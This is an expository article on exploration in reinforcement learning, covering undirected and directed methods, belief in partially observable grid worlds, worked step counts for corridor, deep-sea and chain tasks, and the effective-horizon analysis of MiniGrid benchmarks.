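# Directed and Undirected Exploration in Partially Observable Grid Worlds, and How to Build Environments That Require Exploration

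## What are directed and undirected exploration, and what is a partially observable grid world?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns what to do by acting and collecting rewards. The agent usually starts out knowing nothing about its task, so it has to explore, which means taking actions to find something out rather than because they already look rewarding. Exploration is undirected when the agent acts by chance, and directed when it uses what it has already seen to head for what it hasn't. Much of the research on the difference uses grid worlds, which are simulated mazes made of square cells, often with most of the maze out of the agent's sight. Grid worlds take little compute and are easy to inspect. They are also small enough that an agent moving at random may reach the goal often enough to learn the way there, so a good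 score doesn't necessarily mean that the agent can explore on purpose.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

At each time step the environment is in some state $s$. In a maze, the state is the agent's position plus whatever else can change, such as whether a door is open. The agent takes an action $a$, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a numerical reward $r$. An episode is one run of this loop, from a start state until the task ends or time runs out. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state; the random policy gives every action the same probability. When the next state depends only on the current state and action, the task is a Markov decision process.

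The agent tries to get a high return, $G = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, which is the sum of the rewards in an episode, with later rewards reduced by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that arrives after 100 steps adds about 0.37 to the return. The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy.

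An agent that knew the true $Q$ of the best policy would have no reason to explore, since it could always take the highest-valued action. In practice it has only an estimate learned from its own experience. If it visits only a small part of the environment, it knows only that part, but if it spends its time exploring unfamiliar parts, it gives up reward it could have had. Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, call this trade-off between exploration and exploitation a crucial open problem in the field.

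Two learning algorithms are common in grid-world research. DQN (deep Q-network) trains a neural network to estimate $Q$ and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) trains a network to output action probabilities and gradually raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected.

### Exploring by chance and exploring on purpose

*Efficient Exploration In Reinforcement Learning* (Thrun, 1992), a Carnegie Mellon University technical report, divided exploration methods into undirected and directed ones. Undirected methods choose exploratory actions at random, without using any record of what the agent has tried or seen. Directed methods use such a record, or a model or belief built from it, to pick actions that lead to something the agent does not yet know.

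The commonest undirected method is epsilon-greedy: with a small probability $\varepsilon$ the agent takes an action at random, and otherwise it takes the one with the highest estimated value. DQN normally explores this way. Boltzmann choice (or softmax) is smoother, and gives each action a probability that rises with its estimated value:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)/\tau}}$$

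The choice is nearly uniform at a high temperature $\tau$ and nearly greedy at a low one. PPO usually relies on an entropy bonus, a term in its training objective that favours spread-out action probabilities to keep the policy from settling on one action too early.

Boltzmann choice uses the agent's value estimates, but it is still undirected because it has no information about where the agent's knowledge is limited. If two actions have the same estimated value, they get the same probability, even when the agent has tried one of them a thousand times and the other never. *Efficient Exploration*, a set of lecture notes from Technion, also lists as undirected a variant of epsilon-greedy that sets $\varepsilon$ to $c/n(s)$, where $n(s)$ counts the agent's visits to the state. The count determines how often the agent acts randomly but doesn't affect where it goes when it does.

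Directed methods differ mainly in what they keep a record of. The simplest count visits and steer towards the states with the fewest. Others go by recency: in Richard Sutton's DYNA system, as Ishii, Yoshida and Yoshimoto (2002), in *Control of exploitation–exploration meta-parameter in reinforcement learning*, describe it, the agent gets extra reward for an action according to how long ago it last tried that action in that state, which suits environments that change. A third family is optimistic about whatever it has not yet tested. The R-max algorithm assumes that any action the agent has tried fewer than a set number of times pays the highest possible reward, and then simply plans for the most reward under that assumption. The agent either collects the reward or finds out that the assumption was wrong. In the one-state case, where the agent just chooses repeatedly among several options,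 the UCB1 rule picks the option with the highest

$$\hat r(a) + \sqrt{\frac{2 \log n}{N(a)}}$$

where $\hat r(a)$ is the average reward from option $a$ so far, $N(a)$ the number of times the agent has tried it, and $n$ the number of choices so far. The second term is large for neglected options and shrinks with each try. Information gain is the most deliberate criterion: the agent picks the action that it expects to reduce its uncertainty the most. Many of these ideas reach a modern agent as an exploration bonus, extra reward that the learning algorithm adds for novel or informative situations.

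In *Active Exploration in Dynamic Environments*, Thrun and Moller argued against random exploration because it makes an agent spend a lot of time in regions it already knows well while other regions stay poorly explored. They also objected that when some experiences are harmful, an agent in its random phase repeats the same mistakes. They proposed instead a "competence map", a second network that learns to predict the error of the agent's world model in each region. The agent then goes where it expects the error to be large.

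Thrun and Moller tested directed exploration on a simulated robot that had to get around an obstacle to a goal by either of two equally good paths. Under purely random exploration, the robot crashed in 9,993 of 10,000 runs, and its final controller found neither path. A robot that only exploited what it knew crashed in 11,000 of 15,000 runs and found one path. The directed robot crashed in 4,000 of 15,000 runs and found both. The task was very hard for random exploration, though, because every crash sent the robot back to the start and random motion reached the goal with probability 0.0007. Thrun and Moller also acknowledged that their method tries to cover roughly the whole space, and that many spaces are too large to cover even once.

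Thrun and Moller cite a proof in Thrun's report that, in various deterministic domains with discrete states, directed rules of this sort keep learning time from growing exponentially with the number of states. An agent can also avoid that growth without special machinery. In *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning Applied to Finding Shortest Paths*, Koenig and Simmons (1992) proved that ordinary Q-learning, the table-based ancestor of DQN, becomes tractable on such problems if the designer either penalizes every action or starts all the value estimates high.

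Both changes work in much the same way. When an action fails, its estimate drops and the untried actions look better, so an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate moves on to those it hasn't tried. The table of values therefore also records where the agent has been. A designer can build in directed exploration through the reward function or the starting values without calling it that, so you can't tell how an agent explores from the algorithm's name alone.

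### A grid world with a limited view

*Minigrid & Miniworld* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai and colleagues, 2023) describes MiniGrid, the best-known library of grid worlds. Each environment is a rectangle of tiles, and each tile is empty or holds an object such as a wall, a key, a door or the goal. The agent has seven actions: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, drop, toggle (which opens a door, for instance) and done. In an empty room only the first three have any effect, so on average four in seven of the random policy's steps do nothing.

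By default the agent sees only a 7 by 7 patch of the grid, which turns as the agent turns. The agent is in the middle of the patch's near edge, so it sees six rows ahead, three columns to either side and nothing behind. In most tasks walls also block its view. Each cell is encoded as three numbers, for the kind of object, its colour and, if it is a door, whether it is open, closed or locked. The agent also receives its compass direction and a short text instruction, such as "get to the green goal square".

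Reward is sparse: the agent gets nothing until it completes the task. The formula on the reference page for the empty room, Farama Foundation's *Empty*, is

$$1 - 0.9 \times \frac{\text{steps used}}{\text{step limit}}$$

for success and 0 for failure. An agent that succeeds halfway through its allowance scores 0.55, and one that succeeds on the last permitted step scores 0.1. This looks like the step charge in Koenig and Simmons's proof, but it does a different job. The deduction applies only once the agent has reached the goal. Before the first success every episode returns 0 however the agent spent it, and so nothing in the reward marks a stale route as worse than a fresh one.

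In MiniGrid, a short function generates the layout at the start of each episode, and what changes depends on the task. In the plain empty room, the agent always starts in the corner opposite the goal, and the "random" variants change only its starting place. Other tasks change the rooms, doors, objects and goal. Moves are deterministic by default, so the agent may be uncertain about things it has not seen or does not remember, but rarely about what "move forward" will do.

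### Hidden state and belief

A task is partially observable when the agent's current observation does not reveal everything it needs to act well. In a 16 by 16 MiniGrid room, the walls leave 196 cells inside, and the agent's 7 by 7 view covers at most a quarter of them. In the 5 by 5 grid of *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025), hiding the reward's coordinates is enough to make the task partially observable. The agent then observes only its own coordinates, so it has to search for the reward instead of walking to a known place. Experimenters sometimes make grids fully visible on purpose. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) does this partly to remove memory, belief updating and the exploration trade-off from the task.

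The formal model is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio et al., 2023) writes it as a tuple $\langle S, A, \Omega, P, P_0, R, O, \gamma \rangle$. The states $S$, actions $A$, transition probabilities $P$, starting distribution $P_0$, rewards $R$ and discount $\gamma$ are the same as in an ordinary Markov decision process. A POMDP hides the state from the agent and adds a set of possible observations $\Omega$ and a function $O(o \mid s, a)$, which gives the probability of observing $o$ when the state is $s$ and the agent has just taken action $a$.

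What it can have is a belief, the probabilities it assigns to the possible hidden states given everything it has observed so far:

$$b_t(s) = \Pr(s_t = s \mid o_0, a_0, o_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

After each action and observation the agent can bring the belief up to date with Bayes' rule:

$$b_{t+1}(s') = \frac{1}{Z}\, O(o_{t+1} \mid s', a_t) \sum_s P(s' \mid s, a_t)\, b_t(s)$$

The sum gives the probability of each state the agent might now be in, the factor $O$ gives more weight to the states that fit the new observation, and $Z$ rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1.

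In a corridor task, for example, $K$ dead-end corridors, each $L$ cells long, meet at the start cell. In each episode, the environment randomly picks one corridor and places the goal at its end, and the agent cannot see the goal until it gets there. With four corridors, the agent's belief starts at one quarter for each. If the agent walks to the end of the first corridor and doesn't find the goal, the belief becomes zero for that corridor and one third for each of the others.

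To act optimally, the agent needs only its position and this belief. Beck and colleagues note that the optimal policy in a POMDP depends on either the full history or a summary that keeps everything relevant, such as the belief. The current observation alone may not be enough. If the junction looks the same on every return, an agent that uses only the current observation cannot tell whether it has tried none of the corridors or three.

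Hidden facts can also change while the agent is elsewhere. Ishii and colleagues use a 2 by 2 maze in which an invisible barrier may or may not stand between start and goal. The shortest route is one step without the barrier and three with it, and the agent learns about the barrier only by walking into it. The estimated probability that the barrier is present is $(\tau \bar z + 1)/(\tau + 2)$, where $\bar z$ is the share of tests in which the agent hit the barrier, weighted towards recent tests, and $\tau$ (not the temperature above) is the effective number of tests. After eight tests that all found the barrier, the estimate is 0.9. Since $\tau$ shrinks with every episode, the estimate moves back towards one half if the agent stops checking. This forgetting gives the agent a principled reason to check again.

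### Exploration during training and search within an episode

The word "exploration" means two things in this literature. Exploration during training means finding rewarding behaviour over many episodes, so that the agent can learn a policy from it. In the empty 16 by 16 room, for example, the goal is always in the same corner, and the agent's only difficulty is reaching it the first few times so that it has some reward to learn from. Once it has learned the route, it has nothing left to look for. Search within an episode means gathering information about something the environment randomizes in each episode. In the corridor task, for example, even a perfectly trained agent has to look into corridors in every episode.

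Zintgraf, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning*, call the first meta-exploration and the second task-exploration. Their setting is meta-reinforcement learning, where an agent trains on a family of tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. The agent may get several attempts at the same task before the environment draws another, and Beck and colleagues treat these attempts as a single episode of a POMDP. When the task is to find something hidden, an "episode" therefore lasts until the hidden thing moves.

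An agent may need to explore during training to learn how to search well within an episode. In Zintgraf and colleagues' Treasure Mountain, a treasure lies somewhere on a circle of tall grass and the agent has 100 steps to find it. It can walk around the circle until it bumps into the treasure, or it can climb a mountain in the middle, see where the treasure is and go straight there. Climbing carries an extra penalty at every step but gives a higher total reward. VariBAD, an earlier method that learns to keep a belief but gets no exploration bonus in training, always learned to walk the circle because it never explored climbing enough to learn that it was better. With bonuses for unfamiliar situations and for situations the belief model predicted badly, the agent learned to climb in all ten training runs.

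An agent can also have perfect inference and still fail to learn a task. In another experiment by Zintgraf and colleagues, a simulated running robot has 200 steps to find out whether the current task rewards running forwards or backwards, and it receives the reward only when it is more than 5 units from its starting point. The agent was given the exact belief about the direction, so it had no inference left to learn. It still averaged a return of −3.0, because it rarely went far enough during ordinary training to reach the reward. With a bonus for unfamiliar combinations of position and belief, the same agent averaged 824.

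The opposite failure is also possible. In a task with short corridors, random movement often finds the goal, so the agent gets plenty of reward in training. But an agent without memory may still search badly, re-entering corridors it has already found empty, and a bonus that only increases the reward it gets in training would not fix this.

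## How far does random exploration get in a grid world?

A random agent keeps re-entering empty corridors but still finds the goal eventually. For the corridor task, you can calculate exactly how long this takes on average. It is a few hundred steps, which a computer simulates almost instantly. In other grids of similar size, a random agent would need longer than anyone could wait. The difference depends mostly on how far a wrong move sets the agent back, and little on the distance to the goal.

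### The corridor task in numbers

Suppose the agent moves one cell at every step, so it never turns in place or bumps into a wall, and the episode ends only when it finds the goal. At the junction it enters each of the $K$ corridors with equal probability. Inside a corridor it steps outwards or back with probability one half each, and at a dead end it can only step back.

Let $h(x)$ be the average number of steps the agent needs to reach the end of some corridor, whichever it is, from a cell at distance $x$ from the junction. Then $h(L) = 0$, $h(0) = 1 + h(1)$, and in between

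$$h(x) = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}h(x-1) + \tfrac{1}{2}h(x+1)$$

The solution is $h(x) = L^2 - x^2$, so a trip from the junction to a dead end takes $L^2$ steps on average, false starts included. The trip back also takes $L^2$, because it is the same walk with the two ends swapped. All corridors look alike to the agent, so each trip out ends at the goal with probability $1/K$. On average that makes $K$ trips out and $K-1$ trips back:

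$$K L^2 + (K-1)L^2 = (2K-1)L^2$$

With four corridors of ten cells, this comes to 700 steps.

A systematic agent walks each corridor to its end and never enters the same one twice. If the goal is in the $j$-th corridor it tries, it spends $2L$ steps on each of the $j-1$ empty ones and $L$ on the last, or $(2j-1)L$ in all. Since $j$ is equally likely to be any number from 1 to $K$, the average is $KL$, or 40 steps. The worst case is $(2K-1)L$, or 70.

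A third agent, between these two, picks a corridor at random and walks straight to the end, but forgets which corridors it has tried. It also makes $K$ trips out on average, so it needs $(2K-1)L = 70$ steps. Of the 660-step gap between 700 and 40, 630 steps therefore come from turning around partway and 30 from forgetting.

| Agent (four corridors) | Average steps | $L=10$ | $L=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
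| Random walk | $(2K-1)L^2$ | 700 | 2,800 |
| Random corridor, walked to its end | $(2K-1)L$ | 70 | 140 |
| Systematic search | $KL$ | 40 | 80 |

MiniGrid is harder for the random agent because it has to face the right way before it can move, and four of its seven actions do nothing here. If the four corridors form a cross and the agent picks uniformly among all seven actions, the same kind of calculation gives about 5,600 steps. The systematic agent needs at most 77, because it adds only seven turns to its 70 moves.

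Koenig (1997), in *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information*, gives a general bound that covers mazes like this one. If the agent can undo every move, a random walk needs on average at most about $e \times d$ steps, where $e$ is the number of actions added up over all states and $d$ is the distance to the goal. In the corridor task $e = 2KL = 80$ and $d = 10$, so the bound is 800, not far above the true average of 700. Koenig also describes a method that keeps a good record, taking an untried action whenever there is one and otherwise retracing its earlier steps. It uses each action at most twice, so it needs at most $2e$ steps, or 160 here. In a maze, a good record therefore reduces the number of steps by something like a factor of the goal's distance. That matters a great deal for a robot, but in a fast simulator you can often run the random agent for longer instead.

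### Deep sea

Running for longer is no help in the deep-sea problem. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) sets the problem on an $N \times N$ grid. The agent starts in the top-left cell and at each step moves down one row and either left or right. The episode ends after $N$ steps, and the agent opens a chest in the bottom-right cell only if it chooses "right" all $N$ times. The action that means "right" varies from cell to cell, so repeating one action doesn't help.

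A policy that picks between the two actions at random opens the chest with probability $(1/2)^N$. At $N=20$, the grid has only 400 cells, but the policy opens the chest in one episode out of 1,048,576. At $N=50$ the agent needs about $10^{15}$ episodes.

Suppose an agent goes right wherever it knows how and guesses where it doesn't. Each wrong guess loses the episode but teaches the agent the correct action for one more cell on the diagonal. It opens the chest after about $N$ episodes at worst and about half that on average.

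Each step right along the diagonal also gives a reward of $-0.01/N$, and the chest is equally likely to hold a treasure worth 1 or a bomb worth $-1$. An agent that only exploits its best guess values the unopened chest at zero, so it expects to lose reward by going there and never goes. Epsilon-greedy does worse than choosing actions at random, because its greedy choices lead away from the chest. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, an agent that has learned the penalty for moving right does so with probability 0.05, and the chance of doing so 20 times in a row is about $10^{-26}$.

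Even some directed agents fail. Osband and colleagues consider one that explores only when it will learn something from the very next step. Once it knows what both actions do in the start cell, it has nothing more to learn there, so it stops going right. An agent can succeed by valuing an action for the chances to learn that it opens up later, which they call deep exploration. An optimistic agent does this by assuming there is treasure until it sees otherwise. A randomized agent draws one plausible set of values before each episode and acts on it throughout. About half of its draws imply that there is treasure, so it needs about $2N$ episodes, twice as many as the optimistic agent.

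Osband and colleagues gave these agents full knowledge of the grid except which action is which and what the chest holds. Neural-network agents that start without this knowledge show the same split. In *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization* (2023), a plain actor-critic agent (the family PPO belongs to) could not solve grids deeper than about 14 within 100,000 episodes. Random success is already rare at roughly that depth, where a random policy opens the chest about six times in 100,000 episodes. The paper's directed method solved a grid of depth 250 within a million episodes in 99 of 100 runs. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports a similar test on sizes from 10 to 50, with 10,000 episodes each. Only bootstrapped DQN, which keeps several value estimates and follows one of them for a whole episode, performed well as the grid grew.

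### What makes the cost exponential

In the corridor task a wrong step costs one step back, while in the deep sea it costs the whole episode. Koenig isolates this effect with chains of $n$ states in which the agent has to get from one end to the other. In the reset chain, every state after the first offers one action that moves forward and one that returns to the start. A random walk needs

$$3 \cdot 2^{n-2} - 2$$

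steps on average. With 21 states the goal is 20 steps away, and the random walk takes about 1.6 million. On an ordinary line of 21 cells it would take 400.

Random exploration can take exponentially long even when mistakes are easy to undo, as Koenig's quicksand chain shows. In this chain, a wrong action moves the agent back only one state, and one correct action undoes it. But there are two wrong actions for every right one, so the random agent drifts backwards. It needs $2^{n+1} - 3n - 1$ steps for $n$ states, or about 4.2 million for 21 states. A maze avoids this exponential growth because it is balanced, meaning that as many actions lead into each cell as lead out of it. Koenig proves the $e \times d$ bound for every deterministic task with this property, even if the agent can't directly reverse its moves.

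Step limits can spoil a balanced maze. Suppose the corridor task stops each episode after exactly $L$ steps. The random agent then has to pick the right corridor and never turn back, which happens with probability

$$\frac{1}{K} \cdot \frac{1}{2^{L-1}}$$

For $K=4$ and $L=10$ this is one episode in 2,048, or about 20,000 steps instead of 700. For $L=20$ it is one in two million. The maze is the same, but the reset at the end of each episode now discards partial progress, as in the reset chain. A generous limit on episode length does far less harm.

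Whether failure erases progress also affects how hard it is to meet a series of requirements in order, such as finding a key, opening a door and then reaching what is behind it. If there are ten stages and a random attempt passes each with probability one half, an agent that keeps its progress needs 20 attempts on average, while one that returns to the first stage after every failure needs 2,046. A MiniGrid agent that has picked up a key can hold on to it while it moves randomly, so the expected times for the stages roughly add up. But it loses the key when time runs out, so if the limit is tight, the probabilities of passing the stages multiply instead.

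### Covering length

Liu and Brunskill (2018), in *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient*, ask when an agent can learn efficiently by acting at random first and exploiting afterwards. Their analysis uses the covering length, the number of steps an agent needs, from any starting point, to take every action in every state at least once with probability at least one half. They build on a theorem by Even-Dar and Mansour, which bounds the time Q-learning needs to learn nearly correct values by a polynomial in the covering length, so random exploration is enough if the random policy has a short covering length.

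In the corridor task, an agent walking at random has to see all four dead ends. This takes $4 \times (1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \frac14) \approx 8.3$ trips out on average, or about 1,570 steps including the trips back, and the covering length is of the same order. In the reset chain, the covering length grows like $2^n$.

Liu and Brunskill bound the random walk's covering length using two quantities: the long-run share of time the walk spends in its least-visited state, and a measure of how narrow the worst bottleneck is, such as a doorway between two rooms. In the reset chain, the share of time roughly halves with each state further along, so the walk visits the last state exponentially rarely. No state can become that rare when the actions are "locally symmetric", meaning that any action leading from one state to another has a counterpart leading back with the same probability. Most grid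 worlds satisfy this condition. MiniGrid strictly doesn't, because no single action undoes "move forward", but the agent can turn round and walk back. In the corridor task, having to turn round made the search about eight times longer, which is far from an exponential increase.

A short route to every state does not guarantee that random exploration will be efficient. In the reset chain, an agent that knows the way can walk straight from end to end, but random actions often return it to the start. Liu and Brunskill see the same problem in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where death returns the player to the start point. They argue that Pong is easy because its rallies are roughly symmetric. These comparisons are more analogies than proofs, since their version of Pong ignores the ball's speed and the edges of the court.

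Covering length is also a crude measure of difficulty. It measures the time needed to see everything, though the agent may need only one route. The Even-Dar and Mansour bound grows faster than the fourth power of the covering length, so it can separate feasible tasks from hopeless ones but can't predict how long training takes. Covering length also ignores rewards, which the effective horizon, a more recent measure, takes into account.

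### Directed exploration in the starting values

All these times are for an agent that acts at random. A learner that always takes the action with the highest estimate may or may not do so. Suppose a Q-learner starts with all its estimates at zero, in a task that gives reward only at the goal, as MiniGrid does. Until it first reaches the goal, every update leaves the estimates at zero, so all actions are tied. If the learner breaks ties at random, it follows a random walk and takes exponentially long to reach the goal in the reset chain.

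As Koenig and Simmons (1996) proved in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, a charge for every step or high starting values removes the exponential cost. With a reward of $-1$ for every step, the update becomes

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow -1 + \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The estimate, with its sign reversed, now stands for the number of steps to the goal by way of that action. Starting at zero is therefore wildly optimistic. When the learner first takes the reset action in the second state of the chain, that estimate falls to $-2$. The forward action is still at zero, so next time the learner goes forward.

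In *Exploration with and without a Map*, Koenig and Simmons trace this learner through a reset chain of six states, breaking every tie in favour of going back. It still reaches the goal in 21 moves, while a random walk averages 46. The gap widens quickly, because the learner's worst case grows only with the cube of the number of states. Koenig and Simmons prove that no algorithm that starts without knowledge of the task has a worst case of a lower order. An agent that builds a map can still do better on particular tasks, and on the six-state chain it needs two fewer moves.

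Changing the starting values works just as well as penalizing each step. If the reward is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, and every estimate starts at 1, then the first try of an action that doesn't reach the goal lowers its estimate from 1 to the discount factor $\gamma$ or less. Discounting therefore has the same effect as the step penalty. Koenig shows that this learner makes exactly the same choices as the one penalized for each step.

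Recording past actions is not enough by itself to achieve this. Koenig also analyses Edge Counting, which always takes the action it has taken least often in the current state. Claude Shannon used a version of it in the 1940s for an electronic mouse that searched a maze. In the reset chain, if ties are broken unluckily, Edge Counting needs exactly as many steps as the random walk needs on average. Its counts hold only local information, whereas Q-learning passes its estimates back from state to state, so estimates near the start come to reflect what the agent has found further along.

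The Q-learner's advantage over a random walk is less certain in a plain maze. Its worst case there is of the same order, $e \times d$, as the random walk's average, so the proofs don't guarantee an improvement in the corridor task. Koenig concluded that grid worlds are poor places to compare search methods, because even bad methods do well in them.

The proofs also assume a deterministic task and a table with a separate entry for every state and action. In a noisy task, the agent has to average over many outcomes, so each update moves the estimate only part of the way toward its target, and the optimism wears off before the agent has tried everything often enough. Liu and Brunskill point out that the known guarantee for noisy tasks requires starting values far above any achievable return, which makes the agent explore extremely aggressively.

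## Why can random exploration solve so many benchmark tasks?

PPO and DQN explore mostly by chance, which takes exponentially long in the worst case. Yet on many standard benchmarks they find an optimal policy within a few million steps. Covering length, which ignores rewards, explains little of this. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) proposed that in many benchmarks the average result of random play already shows which action is best, so an agent can learn to act well by playing at random and comparing scores.

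### What random play reveals

To test this idea, Laidlaw and colleagues built BRIDGE, a dataset of 155 deterministic tasks. It contains 67 tasks from Atari games, 55 levels from Procgen (a suite of procedurally generated video games) and 33 MiniGrid tasks. For each task, a program tried every action in every state it could reach and recorded the next state and the reward in a table. The largest tables cover tens of millions of states.

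With a complete table, you can calculate exactly how well random play does. Let $Q^{\text{rand}}(s,a)$ be the average return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then acts at random until the episode ends. An agent that always takes the action with the highest $Q^{\text{rand}}$ is optimal in 104 of the 155 tasks, even though these values assume that every later action is random.

Laidlaw and colleagues also trained PPO on every task for up to five million steps and checked whether it found an optimal policy.

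| | PPO succeeded | PPO failed |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy on $Q^{\text{rand}}$ is optimal | 80 | 24 |
| Greedy on $Q^{\text{rand}}$ is not optimal | 15 | 36 |

PPO solved 77% of the tasks in the first row and 29% of those in the second. One of the 24 failures in the first row is the first 15 decisions of Montezuma's Revenge, where random play ranks the actions correctly but earns a reward so rarely that you would need an enormous number of episodes to see the ranking. One of the 15 successes in the second row is a 30-decision version of Pong. PPO probably does well there because hitting the ball is the same skill in every rally, so it doesn't have to learn each moment of the game separately.

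The two-thirds figure also depends on how long the tasks are. To keep the tables manageable, Laidlaw and colleagues cut the Atari games short, and 41 of the 67 Atari tasks last 20 decisions or fewer, about ten seconds of play. Breakout has the property at 10 and 20 decisions but not at any longer length they tried, from 30 to 200. Pong has it at 20 decisions but not from 30 to 100. BRIDGE also includes several lengths of the same game, so the 155 tasks are not independent evidence.

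All 33 MiniGrid tasks have the property because of how BRIDGE rewards them. Its tables give each state and action one fixed reward, so they can't include MiniGrid's deduction for steps used. The agent therefore gets the same reward for reaching the goal at any point within 100 steps, and nothing otherwise. In such a task, the value of a state under random play is proportional to the probability that random play reaches the goal in the time left. That probability is the average of the probabilities after each possible action, so the best action leads to a probability at least as high as the current one. If the agent always takes the best action, the probability never falls. If it was above zero at the start, it can't be zero when time runs out, so the agent must have reached the goal.

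The same argument applies to any deterministic task with one all-or-nothing reward that random play can reach. It applies to the deep-sea grid too, if you leave out the small penalties and the bomb, even though random play needs about a million episodes to open the chest when the grid is 20 deep. The property is guaranteed in a sparse grid world, so you can't use it to judge how hard the task is. The difficulty depends on how many random episodes the agent needs before it can tell the best action from the others.

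### GORP and the effective horizon

Laidlaw and colleagues measure this with a deliberately simple learning algorithm called GORP (Greedy Over Random Policy). GORP builds a plan one action at a time. In a task with $A$ actions and $T$ steps per episode, each round goes as follows:

1. List every possible sequence of the next $k$ actions. There are $A^k$ of them.
2. For each sequence, play $m$ episodes. In each one, replay the plan so far, then take the $k$ actions, then act at random until the episode ends.
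3. Average the $m$ returns for each sequence.
4. Add the first action of the best sequence to the plan, and start the next round one step further on.

After $T$ rounds the plan covers a whole episode. Each round takes $A^k m$ episodes of $T$ steps, so the total cost is

$$T^2 A^k m = T^2 A^{\,k + \log_A m}$$

With $k=1$, GORP estimates $Q^{\text{rand}}$ and acts greedily on it. A larger $k$ helps when random play ranks the next action wrongly, for instance because a small nearby reward outweighs a bigger one further away. The algorithm searches the next $k$ steps exhaustively and uses random play only to evaluate the positions it reaches. Most BRIDGE tasks need only a small $k$, but Breakout at 200 decisions needs 105.

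Let $m_k$ be the smallest number of episodes per sequence that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. The effective horizon is

$$H = \min_k \left(k + \log_A m_k\right)$$

and the cost of GORP with the best settings is $T^2A^H$. Trying out whole action sequences until one works takes up to about $T A^T/2$ steps, so $H$ plays roughly the part that the full episode length plays in the worst case. If $H$ is much smaller than $T$, random exploration is feasible.

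Consider a task with two actions and 20 steps, where one sequence of 20 actions earns a reward of 1 and all others earn nothing. After the correct first action, random play completes the sequence on average once in $2^{19} = 524{,}288$ episodes. GORP therefore needs about 360,000 episodes for a 50% chance of seeing the reward at least once, and $H$ is close to 20. Searching deeper doesn't help, because each extra step of exhaustive search halves the episodes needed per sequence but doubles the number of sequences.

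Suppose instead that every correct action earns 1 and that the agent earns nothing after its first mistake. Any episode that begins with the correct action returns at least 1, and any other returns 0. One episode per action is enough, so $k=1$, $m=1$ and $H=1$, and GORP finds the best policy in $20^2 \times 2 = 800$ steps. If each sequence of actions leads to a different state, the task has about a million states, and an agent that had to visit them all would need far more steps.

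Giving all of these rewards at the end of the episode does not affect GORP, because each episode returns the same total as before. The averages are therefore the same, and $H$ is still 1. Delaying rewards does not in itself make a task hard for random exploration, as long as a better action raises the average total by enough to detect.

In general, the number of episodes depends on the gap between the best action and the next best. Let $Q^1 = Q^{\text{rand}}$, and let each further $Q^{i+1}$ replace one more step of random play with the best choice:

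$$Q^{i+1}_t(s,a) = R(s,a) + \max_{a'} Q^i_{t+1}(s',a')$$

where $t$ is the time step and $s'$ the next state. If acting greedily on $Q^k$ is optimal and no reward is negative, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$H \le k + \max \log_A \frac{Q^k_t(s,a)\,V^*_t(s)}{\Delta^k_t(s)^2} + \log_A\big(6 \ln(2TA^k)\big)$$

Here $V^*$ is the value of playing optimally, $\Delta^k$ is the gap in $Q^k$ between the best action and the next best, and the maximum runs over the states on an optimal path. In the sparse example, $Q$ and $\Delta$ are both $2^{-19}$ and $V^*$ is 1, so the middle term is 19. For the first 50 decisions of the Atari game Freeway, the bound on $H$ is 10.2. Trying action sequences there could take about $10^{25}$ steps, but PPO needed 329,000 and DQN 40,000.

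### MiniGrid task by task

For each MiniGrid task, Laidlaw and colleagues report the number of states, an upper bound on $H$ and a "planning window", which is how many steps ahead an agent must look if it ignores every later reward. These grids reward the agent only for solving the task, so the window is the length of the shortest solution. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures with $T = 100$. Random search takes $T^2A^H$ steps. The directed algorithm R-max, which assumes that any action it has not yet tried in a state gives the maximum reward, needs at most $S \times A \times T$ steps in a deterministic task with $S$ states.

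| Task | States | Shortest solution | $H$ (at most) | Random search | R-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty 5×5 | 37 | 5 | 1.6 | 58,000 | 11,000 |
| Empty 16×16 | 785 | 27 | 7.9 | 59 million | 240,000 |
| DoorKey 16×16 | 358,000 | 29 | 14.1 | $9\times10^{14}$ | 210 million |
| KeyCorridorS3R3 | 108,000 | 17 | 5.5 | 190 million | 65 million |
| SimpleCrossingS11N5 | 85 | 21 | 6.9 | $2\times10^{9}$ | 51,000 |
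| LavaCrossingS11N5 | 85 | 21 | 10.4 | $1\times10^{12}$ | 51,000 |
| MultiRoom-N6 | 11,200 | 46 | 24.8 | $2\times10^{23}$ | 6.7 million |

Both cost columns are upper bounds, and real learners are often faster. Still, the differences between tasks are very large, and the number of states doesn't predict them well. KeyCorridorS3R3 has about ten times as many states as MultiRoom-N6 but is far easier to solve by random play. In MultiRoom, the agent has to pass through a chain of rooms and open the doors between them, and random play almost never gets through them all within 100 steps.

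The two crossing tasks in the table differ only in what happens after a mistake. They have the same number of states and equally long solutions, but walls block the way in one and lava in the other. Walking into a wall wastes a step, while walking into lava ends the episode. Replacing the walls with lava adds 3.5 to the bound on $H$ and multiplies the bound on the cost by about 500.

Directed exploration gains little in the smallest room or in KeyCorridorS3R3, where the two bounds are within a factor of about five, so a good score there is weak evidence that an agent can explore on purpose. In MultiRoom-N6, the bounds differ by a factor of more than $10^{16}$.

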